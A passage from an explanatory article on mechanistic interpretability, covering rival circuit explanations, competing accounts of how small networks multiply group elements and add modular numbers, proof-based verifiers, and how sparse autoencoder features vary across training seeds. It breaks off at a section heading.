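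Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why so many circuits pass. A model's preference for the right name over a wrong one is roughly a sum of contributions from thousands of edges, and a circuit gives the right answer whenever its contributions add up to more than zero. Suppose the contributions are 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1. The first alone gives the right answer, and so do the second and third together. These two circuits share no edges, and the full model adds up all five contributions. On this account, the circuits are different samples from one large computation.

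### Rivals, copies or errors of method

When two circuits for the same task, P and Q, both pass, researchers can learn more by testing them inside the intact model than by comparing their scores. They corrupt the edges that only P contains, then those that only Q contains, then both sets together, and check each time whether the model still does the task.

| Corrupt P's own edges | Corrupt Q's own edges | Corrupt both | Likely explanation |
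|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Fails | P includes a necessary part that Q misses |
| Works | Works | Fails | P and Q contain redundant copies |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | P and Q each contain a necessary part of one mechanism |
| Works | Works | Works | The differences come from the method |

If the early-layer and late-layer circuits in GPT-2 small gave the first pattern, they would be rivals, and evidence from the model would have settled which one to prefer. The third pattern would mean both accounts are incomplete. The copying experiments lead us to expect the fourth pattern for the edges that appeared in only one band.

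The second pattern needs a further check, because a component can be idle until another one fails and then take over. Chen and colleagues distinguish such backups from mechanisms that are always active. To test which kind Q is, a researcher can leave the model undamaged and copy activations into Q from a prompt with a different answer. The scores of the two names should shift if Q is active and stay nearly the same if it is only a backup.

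Even this won't distinguish between two algorithms proposed for the same edges, such as the two formulas for XOR. Distinguishing them requires interchange interventions on the individual steps and a defensible claim about which activations correspond to each step.

Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, one of the models in which Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits. Corrupting the edges of conflicting circuits in that model would show whether the disagreement over layers comes from the model or the settings.

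## Two published accounts of one kind of network, and a proof that tested them

Researchers have investigated one dispute between rival explanations much further than the one over GPT-2 small. Two teams studied small networks of the same design, trained on the same task, and published different algorithms to explain how they work. A third team found structure that both had missed and tested explanations by trying to turn them into mathematical proofs about the networks.

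The networks multiply elements of a finite group. A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the six ways to shuffle three cards. Suppose the cards are A, B and C from top to bottom. Swapping the top two gives B, A, C, and then moving the top card to the bottom gives A, C, B. Swapping the bottom two cards of the original stack gives the same result. The order matters, because moving the top card to the bottom before swapping the top two gives C, B, A.

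Most of the dispute concerns S5, the group of all 120 shuffles of five cards. The network receives two shuffles, $x$ and $y$, and has to pick the single shuffle $xy$ that equals the two combined. Each neuron has a table $l$ with a number for every possible $x$, and a table $r$ with a number for every possible $y$. It adds the two numbers and applies ReLU, and a third table $u$ determines how much the result raises or lowers the score of each candidate answer $z$. Apart from a constant for each answer, the score is

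$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[\,l_i(x) + r_i(y)\,].$$

Everyone accepts this formula. The teams disagreed about what method the numbers in the tables carry out.

### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. For three cards, we can use matrices of zeros and ones that rearrange a list as the shuffle rearranges the cards. Swapping the top two cards gives

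$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, counts the cards that stay in place. It is 1 for this swap and 3 for the shuffle that does nothing. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(xy)$.
3. For each candidate $z$, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes $z$, and use the trace as the score.

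If $z$ is the right answer, undoing it puts every card back and the trace reaches its maximum. In the three-card example, a wrong answer leaves at least two cards out of place, so the trace is 1 or 0.

Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks used irreducible representations, which can't be split into smaller ones. The 3 × 3 matrices above can be split, because none of them changes the list (1, 1, 1). Discarding the direction of that list leaves 2 × 2 matrices that move the corners of a triangle. A simpler representation, the sign, assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

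In the main S5 network, the sign and one four-dimensional representation accounted for almost all the variation in the input tables. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the neurons' activations that matched the four-dimensional $\rho(xy)$, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups.

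The matrix multiplication is the weakest part of the account. A neuron can add two numbers and apply ReLU, but multiplying matrices also requires multiplying numbers. In the neurons that handled the four-dimensional representation, only 11.3 per cent of the variation matched $\rho(xy)$. The ablation shows that this part matters, but not how the neurons compute it.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, smaller groups inside the full one. For three cards, doing nothing and swapping the top two form a subgroup, since combining them never moves the bottom card, C. If we follow each with a shuffle that moves C to the top, we get the two shuffles that put C on top, which form a coset, a shifted copy of the subgroup. The subgroup's cosets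 sort the six shuffles by where C ends up. If we do the extra shuffle first instead, the cosets sort them by which card ends up at the bottom.

A neuron can use cosets to detect whether two shuffles in a row put C on top. One of its tables gives 2, 0 or −2, depending on whether the first shuffle leaves C at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. The other gives −2, 0 or 2, depending on whether the second shuffle moves the top, middle or bottom card to the top. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the second shuffle moves the card from the place where the first left C, which puts C on top. If the first shuffle leaves C in the middle and the second moves the bottom card to the top, C does not end up on top, and the sum is 2, so the neuron is active.

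An active neuron raises the scores of the answers outside its coset. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to respond to them. With five cards, 25 such checks, one for each combination of card and place, are enough to identify the right answer.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5. In most neurons, the numbers in the tables were almost exactly constant within the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Reversing the sign of one input table reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both did no harm, because numbers that cancelled before still cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, as one would expect if ReLU had been discarding useful negative sums.

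They found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They argued that the patterns described in the matrix account were side effects, because numbers that are constant on cosets also tend to line up with particular representations. The two accounts differ in more than notation. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so there is no one-to-one translation between the accounts. The two explanations were incompatible at the same level of detail, and each had evidence from ablations.

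### The structure both had missed

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both descriptions of individual neurons fitted all the networks they examined, but left out how the neurons work together.

The triangle shows the idea. Each 2 × 2 matrix moves the triangle's corners onto one another, so the corners are a finite set of vectors that the representation only rearranges. Wu and colleagues call such a set a $\rho$-set. In S5 networks, the simplest large one has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$ in the set, and all these neurons share a fixed direction $a$. Together they compute

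$$-\sum_{b,b'} \big(b\cdot\rho(z)b'\big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,b\cdot\rho(x)a - a\cdot\rho(y)b'\,\big].$$

Since $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ only rearrange the vectors, we can relabel the vectors without changing the sum, which becomes

$$-\sum_{b,b'} \big(b\cdot\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})b'\big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,a\cdot(b-b')\,\big].$$

The inputs now appear only in $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, a shuffle that leaves everything in place exactly when $z = xy$. In the triangle, a corner's dot product is 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others. For the right answer, the dot product is 1 only when $b = b'$, and ReLU then gives zero, so every remaining term raises the score. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some corners onto others, and some terms with a dot product of 1 lower the score, so the network gets the right answer without any neuron multiplying two matrices.

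This structure also explains both earlier sets of observations. The numbers in each table are combinations of the entries of $\rho$, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Shuffles that send a given corner to the same place form a coset, and each table has the same number for all of them. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that a table with both properties must come from a $\rho$-set. The earlier observations were therefore compatible, even though the algorithms inferred from them conflicted.

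The new account also solved the puzzle of why networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The smallest $\rho$-set for the one they learn more often has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has 10 vectors and needs 100.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested explanations with a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The method uses a program, called a verifier, that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a percentage. This percentage must never be higher than the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A record of the program's run then amounts to a proof that the network is at least that accurate.

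One verifier simply tries all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. It gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, but is hopeless for a network with too many possible inputs to list. An explanation can provide a shortcut:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find its margin, meaning how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong one.
3. Use the differences between the two networks' weights to calculate how much smaller the real network's margin could be.
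4. Count the pairs for which the right answer must still win.

If the idealised margin is 10 and the differences could reduce it by at most 6, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by as much as 12, the verifier can't count that pair as correct, even if the network gets it right.

A more accurate explanation gives an idealised network closer to the real one, so less of the margin is lost and the bound is tighter. An explanation that identifies more structure also reduces the computation needed to check the proof. In the $\rho$-set account, every pair of inputs has the same margin, so the verifier needs to run the idealised network only once.

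### Where the bounds held and where they failed

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, with an average accuracy of almost exactly 100 per cent. The $\rho$-set verifier guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them, but for roughly half the networks its lower bound was 0 per cent. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

Many of these failures had an identifiable cause. In 45 networks, either the direction $a$ varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7 per cent. The explanation failed more often for networks trained on other groups. The same faults appeared in 48 per cent of those trained on shuffles of four cards and 78 per cent of those trained on the even shuffles of five.

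The verifier for the coset account guaranteed 0 per cent for every network. This is weaker evidence against the account than it looks, because Wu and colleagues wrote the verifier themselves and acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. A high bound strongly supports an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the proof was poorly constructed. Still, the coset account leaves gaps that a proof has to fill. Many choices of numbers cancel in the right cases, but some of them would make a poor network because their sums are also close to zero in the wrong cases.

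Wu and colleagues also showed that the interventions used to support the coset account were a weak test of it. They repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where totals wrap round to 0 after 52. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset account can't apply. The results still went in the same direction. Reversing one sign reduced accuracy to zero, reversing both did no harm, and using the absolute value lowered the loss.

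Both published accounts had experimental support, but an attempt at proof showed that they were partial, exposing gaps that the interventions had not. It also exposed gaps in the new account, since Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their S5 networks.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have had a similar argument about how networks do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The Clock algorithm places both numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark later reported it in language models, and Chughtai and colleagues treat it as a special case of their matrix algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues described an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, in which the network takes the midpoint of the two positions, which lies inside the circle, and finds which pair of opposite slices contains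 it.

On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies towards 4, and the midpoint of 9 and 11 lies towards 10. These directions are opposite, but both pairs add up to 8 on the dial. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, whereas the Clock needs multiplication. But the midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the dial, which has no direction, so a Pizza network needs several dials.

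Zhong and colleagues attributed the Pizza to transformers with fixed, uniform attention and the Clock to transformers with learnable attention, so the two explanations were for different networks. They also reported networks that contained both circuits, but two circuits in the same network can both be parts of one mechanism.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both accounts describe versions of one procedure, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder picks out a set of numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets. In their account, networks do this approximately. Each neuron responds to a range of neighbouring answers on a rescaled dial,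 and several dials together single out the right answer. The description fitted networks with one to four layers. It is fairly abstract, though, and two networks could both fit it while using different steps, just as quicksort and mergesort both sort lists but in different ways.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They examined hundreds of trained networks and two that Zhong and colleagues had released, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza. In both released networks, the values entering the first layer of neurons formed nearly the same disc, the shape that the Pizza account predicts. Their evidence covers only small networks trained on modular addition, so it doesn't show that Kantamneni and Tegmark were wrong about language models.

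Researchers still disagree about whether cosets or representations are the more basic description. McCracken and colleagues favor cosets and conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate coset circuits for every group. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, with the neuron's three tables aligned much as Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof assumes small output scores and neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix account to modular multiplication in which some numbers have no inverse.

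### Larger networks, and what a bound proves

Nobody has yet made this method work for a large language model. Gross and colleagues identified one obstacle, which they call "compounding structureless errors". A real network differs from its idealised version in many small ways that follow no pattern, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of these differences. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead, but this would no longer give a guarantee. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck is that researchers have had to write the proofs by hand. It proposes automating this work by building the proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features are shared across layers. This would save labour, but the errors would still accumulate.

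A bound on accuracy describes a network's behaviour, and trying every input would prove it without explaining the mechanism. The evidence about the mechanism comes from how the verifier reaches the bound. Wu and colleagues' verifier compares the real weights with those the explanation implies, so a high bound means the two are close. But the definition of a verifier doesn't require this comparison, so a short proof could rely on one useful fact about a network, such as a symmetry, and leave most of the network's steps unexplained.

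*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Neither property guarantees that an explanation is unique, because two different explanations could both yield tight bounds that take little compute. A bound on accuracy is also a poor measure of how confident a network is in its answers. When Wu and colleagues tried to bound the loss, which depends on confidence, they got no meaningful result, even with the explanation that had worked for accuracy.

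## Whether different feature dictionaries contradict each other

The group networks were small enough for researchers to check rival accounts against the weights. In a large language model, researchers often trace circuits among the latents of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, so their account depends on which of these dictionaries they trained. Two dictionaries for the same layer often contain different latents, so a step in one researcher's circuit may have no counterpart in another's. The two researchers could be describing different mechanisms, or the same one in different terms.

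### Why training has several good solutions

Training a sparse autoencoder minimises $\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, the error in reconstructing the activation $h$ plus a penalty on the latents' total strength. An encoder computes the strengths, $z = \sigma(Wh + b)$, where the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder $D$ holds the latents' directions. Researchers fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could halve the penalty by doubling the directions' lengths and halving the strengths. TopK autoencoders, a common recent type, have no penalty and instead keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each activation.

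Nothing in this objective rewards a latent for pointing in a direction that the network uses. Several dictionaries can also do equally well.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a dictionary has latents along the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstructing the point (1, 1) takes both latents, each at strength 1. If we rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees, its latents point along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and (1, 1) takes only one latent, at strength 1.41. But the point (0, 1) takes one latent in the original dictionary and two in the rotated one, each at strength 0.71, so neither dictionary uses fewer latents for every point.

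The data may give no reason to prefer either dictionary. Suppose the activations lie at eight evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, like the points of a compass, and each dictionary has four latents. If the latents are north, east, south and west, those four points need one latent each and the other four need two. If the latents are north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west, the points that needed two latents now need one, and the rest need two. Both dictionaries reconstruct every point perfectly, and in both, the strengths of the latents used for a point add up to 1.21 on average.

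A dictionary halfway between them has an average total strength of 1.31. Training improves a dictionary in small steps, so the dictionary is unlikely to cross from one good solution to the other and will probably end at whichever is closer to its random starting point.

The two compass dictionaries agree about every activation, and we can convert the strengths in one into those in the other. But their individual latents have different effects when removed. At the north-east point, removing the north latent leaves (0.71, 0), while removing the north-east latent leaves (0, 0).

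Real dictionaries usually have many more latents than the layer has activations, which adds another ambiguity. If a dictionary contains latents along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), it can describe the point (1, 1) with the first two latents or with the third alone. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can reconstruct equally well but activate different latents on some inputs.

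### How much depends on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an autoencoder's initial weights affect the features it learns. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in another so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall.

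They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a match within about 45 degrees is meaningful there, although this threshold would be too lenient in two dimensions.

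Two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents, while dictionaries of 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in any other. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the network uses.

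The 30 per cent overlap depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that, for a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but dictionaries from different seeds kept growing more alike for over 1,000. Researchers who stop training when the error levels off may therefore stop long before the latents match across seeds.

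Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries for a language model. This is an average similarity, so it isn't directly comparable with the 30 per cent figure, which is the share of latents above a threshold. If 60 per cent of the latents matched almost perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.55, the average would also be about 0.8. Nelson and colleagues found a similar average, 0.81, for TopK dictionaries of Pythia-160M, but only about 40 per cent of the latents active in either dictionary on a given input were active in both.

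High agreement between dictionaries can be misleading too. Researchers had reported that archetypal autoencoders, which build their latents from examples in the data, were much more stable than other types. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the dictionaries in that comparison all started from the same initial directions, so their agreement didn't show that training from different starting points led to the same dictionary.

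### What larger dictionaries add

Dictionaries also change with size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They compared them by "stitching", which means inserting a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error.

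Adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one shows whether the two contain different information. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds information that the small dictionary lacked, whereas a rise means the small dictionary already represented that information and the combined dictionary now counts it twice. When the error rose, the researchers swapped the new latent and any related ones for the similar latents in the small dictionary. Adding a latent usually lowered the error if its cosine with every latent in the small dictionary was below 0.7. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure".

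Some of the other latents were finer versions of old ones. In an earlier example from Anthropic, one latent responded to text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

Other latents represented combinations of features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six latents and activate two for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each coloured shape, so it needs to activate only one at a time. Training for sparsity favours the larger dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

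Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the latents' directions instead of on activations. This "meta-autoencoder" rewrote each of 49,152 directions as a sum of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. For example, it broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into entries including scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the labels of a latent's entries picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

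The meta-autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the large dictionary was not just a recombination of simpler parts. Still, these results make differences between large and small dictionaries less worrying. A small dictionary that lacks "make sure" is incomplete, and a list of coloured shapes describes the same images as separate lists of colours and shapes. Such dictionaries contradict each other only if someone claims that one is the complete list of the network's basic features. Differences between dictionaries trained from different seeds are harder to explain this way, because those dictionaries are the same size.

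### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied how the seed affects individual latents. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent in one dictionary, they computed a reappearance rate, which is the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

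The mean reappearance rate was about 75 per cent, but few latents were near the mean. Just over half were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries. About 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The mean is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder weights didn't also have to match.

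Removing stable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable latents from the reconstruction, fed the result back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. They then did the same with four times as many unstable latents, because those are active less often, and the predictions got only modestly worse.

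Stable and unstable latents also responded to different things. Automated labels mentioned fragments of words for 39 per cent of unstable latents and 11 per cent of stable ones, and mentioned phrases for 4 per cent of unstable latents and 32 per cent of stable ones.

With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell at first but then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens. Switching to a type of autoencoder that uses the older penalty on total activation strength cut the share to less than 1 per cent, but reconstruction was noticeably worse at a similar level of sparsity.

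Individual unstable latents seldom reappeared in other dictionaries, but as a group they lay in much the same subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that best contained the unstable latents from one dictionary, and it also fitted those from other dictionaries well. We would expect this if each run used different axes for the same subspace, as in the compass example.

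To check that this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different runs found latents in the same region, but those latents matched the true features poorly.

This artificial example supports the idea of a shared subspace. It also supports the realist view, because the data had 20 true features in that plane and the autoencoders failed to find them. Different runs can therefore describe the same subspace differently without all the descriptions being equally right.

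The subspace in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents cover about 60 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions, or more than 450 of 768. Agreement about such a large region is good evidence that the latents aren't pure noise, but little evidence of what the region represents. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that some unstable latents may have other causes.

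### Concepts with more than one dimension

A shared region might hold a concept that needs more than one axis. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found several such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including the days of the week, whose activations form a loop. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly, so the positions between the days also affect its output.

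An autoencoder can represent a loop with a few latents that together span the plane it lies in, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. Real autoencoders fell between the two. They used more latents than were needed to span the plane, and the latents' ranges overlapped. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Different types of autoencoder divided the week in different ways.

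Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds can also produce different but equally valid descriptions of one concept. Comparing directions may not reveal that the descriptions share a concept, because latents for neighbouring stretches of a curve can point in quite different directions. The researchers had more success grouping latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

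This explains how harmless disagreements can arise, but not how common they are. The unstable latents in GPT-2 often respond to fragments of words, which don't obviously form loops or surfaces as days and colours do.

Nelson and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that if a network has a true mechanism, two dictionaries that propose different mechanisms cannot both be correct. They looked for conditions that would leave only one solution. Roughly, the reconstruction error must be low, latents must occur in varied combinations, and no combination of the latents active on any two inputs can come close to canceling out.

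The last condition prevents two descriptions of the same activation. If strengths $z$ and $z'$ gave the same reconstruction, $D(z - z')$ would be zero. But the condition requires

$$\lVert D(z - z') \rVert^2 \ge (1 - \delta)\lVert z - z' \rVert^2$$

for some $\delta$ below 1, so $z$ and $z'$ must be equal. The compass dictionaries violate it because equal strengths of north and south add up to zero.

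When Nelson and colleagues trained their best autoencoder with different seeds, the overlap in active latents was 99.7 per cent on artificial data but only 38 per cent on Pythia-160M. A simpler change, allowing negative strengths, raised the overlap from 40 to 63 per cent. They suspect that the remaining problem with their best design is that training fails to find the best solution. If so, better training could remove some of the present disagreements between dictionaries.

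### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

A dictionary trained on an MLP can be compared with the MLP's own neurons, which the nonlinearity makes natural units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that many latents in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models were near-copies of single neurons. The paper counts a latent as neuron-like if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron's input and output weights, respectively. In late layers of several models, such latents were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for more than half of all activity.

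They then trained transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, roughly 94 per cent of the neuron-like latents had a match in the other seed, compared with about 9 per cent of the rest. Increasing the dictionary size to a million latents raised the number of shared latents only from 9,800 to 22,000. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

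Neuron-like latents also explained more of what the layer does. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which show how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron-like latents alone, but about 0.05 for the other latents. Even 0.3 is low, so the transcoder as a whole poorly matched the layer's response to small changes. The comparison didn't cover larger interventions.

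The other latents seldom reappear when the seed changes, partly because many of them keep much of their random starting direction, which depends on the seed. In the TopK transcoders, their encoder directions still had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions after training, while the neuron-like latents had moved almost completely away from theirs. In a transcoder of another type, though, most of the active latents moved a long way, whether or not they resembled neurons.

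Another experiment shows that the training objective does little to determine which dictionary a transcoder learns. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions, 92 per cent of the latents ended up at least loosely aligned with a neuron, compared with 11 per cent when they started at random directions. The transcoder also reached the same loss faster.

Some of the other latents are useful. Transcoders had latents for particular two-word phrases, which single neurons almost never represented cleanly. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three neurons that each responded to several things, while the transcoder combined two to four neurons into a latent for red alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such latents. The latent for red could correctly describe how several neurons work together, and a researcher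 who dismissed it because it isn't a neuron might miss that.

### Different coordinates or artefacts of training?

Feature dictionaries trained with different seeds could differ for two reasons. They may describe the same structure in different coordinates, or the latents that change between seeds may be artefacts that reflect the training run more than the network. Barez and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They advise researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features, and to report how stable its latents are across seeds.

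The shared subspaces in GPT-2 and the weekday loop in Llama suggest that different dictionaries describe the same structure in different coordinates. The transcoder latents that stay close to their random starting directions look more like artefacts. Removing unstable latents has little effect, which fits both explanations, because a latent that is a genuine part of a concept would also have little effect if the concept were rarely used. These findings don't contradict one another, since the GPT-2 dictionaries describe the residual stream and the transcoders describe MLPs.

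Measuring what latents do gives more direct evidence. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablated a latent in an image model, recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output, and then did the same with the latent's partner from another seed to get $\delta'$. The pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25,$$

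where the sums run over images that neither autoencoder had seen in training. This means that the difference between the two changes could be at most half the size of the original change.

In three settings, 12, 41 and 70 per cent of the pairs passed. No latent passed when Li paired it with one from a dictionary of random directions, so the successes weren't due to chance. Training with different seeds can produce latents with nearly the same causal effect, though how often this happens depends heavily on the layer and the autoencoder.

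When a latent had no close partner in the other dictionary, Li also tried replacing it with a weighted combination of all the latents in that dictionary. In each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 replacements passed. If the dictionaries were different coordinates for the same structure, we might expect more of them to pass.

But even the two compass dictionaries would fail this test. The best weighted combination of the rotated latents misses half of the squared effect of removing the north latent, twice the amount that Li allows. This is because the north latent is active only for the three northern points, while the north-east and north-west latents are also active at east and west. So if one dictionary fails to reproduce the effect of a latent in another, that doesn't show that the two describe different structures.

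Connections between latents partly translate from one dictionary to another. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied how latents in one layer of Pythia-70M influence latents in the next, using dictionaries trained from different random seeds. Writing each latent from one seed as a combination of a few latents from another recovered 57 per cent of the pattern of influences, compared with 22 per cent when each latent could be matched to only one.

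Combinations recovered 85 per cent of the influences among latents that were active in the original dictionary. This fell to 47 per cent when Li also limited the other dictionary to its active latents. Most of the loss came from latents that had just missed being active. If an autoencoder keeps the 32 strongest latents, the 33rd is set to zero however close it came, so a small difference between two dictionaries can make their circuits look very different.

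A better test would compare groups of latents. Researchers could use Gerasimov and colleagues' method to find groups in two dictionaries that span the same subspace, or they could find groups that represent one concept by checking which latents are active together. They would then ablate each whole group and compare how the output changes. In the compass example, removing all four latents has the same effect in both dictionaries, even though no single latent has an exact counterpart in the other.

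If removing either group of latents changes the output in the same way, and by much more than removing equally strong random directions, the two groups are probably different coordinates for the same structure. If removing either group has no more effect than removing the random directions, the latents in both are probably artefacts. If both removals have large but different effects, the dictionaries contradict each other about what the network represents there.

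A realist would still ask whether one set of axes within a shared subspace fits the network's computation better than others. Researchers could test this by examining the neurons in later layers that read from the subspace. If those neurons mostly respond along a few directions, a dictionary with latents in those directions better describes the next step of the computation. If their directions are spread evenly, as they might be if the network represents weekdays in a circle, their responses give no reason to prefer one set of axes.

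## How flexible the match between network and algorithm may be

The choice of axes matters even more when a researcher claims that a network runs a particular algorithm. The researcher has to say which activations hold each of the algorithm's variables. These could be single neurons, directions or more complicated combinations. With enough freedom in this choice, an algorithm that the network doesn't use can pass every interchange intervention test.

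### A worked interchange intervention

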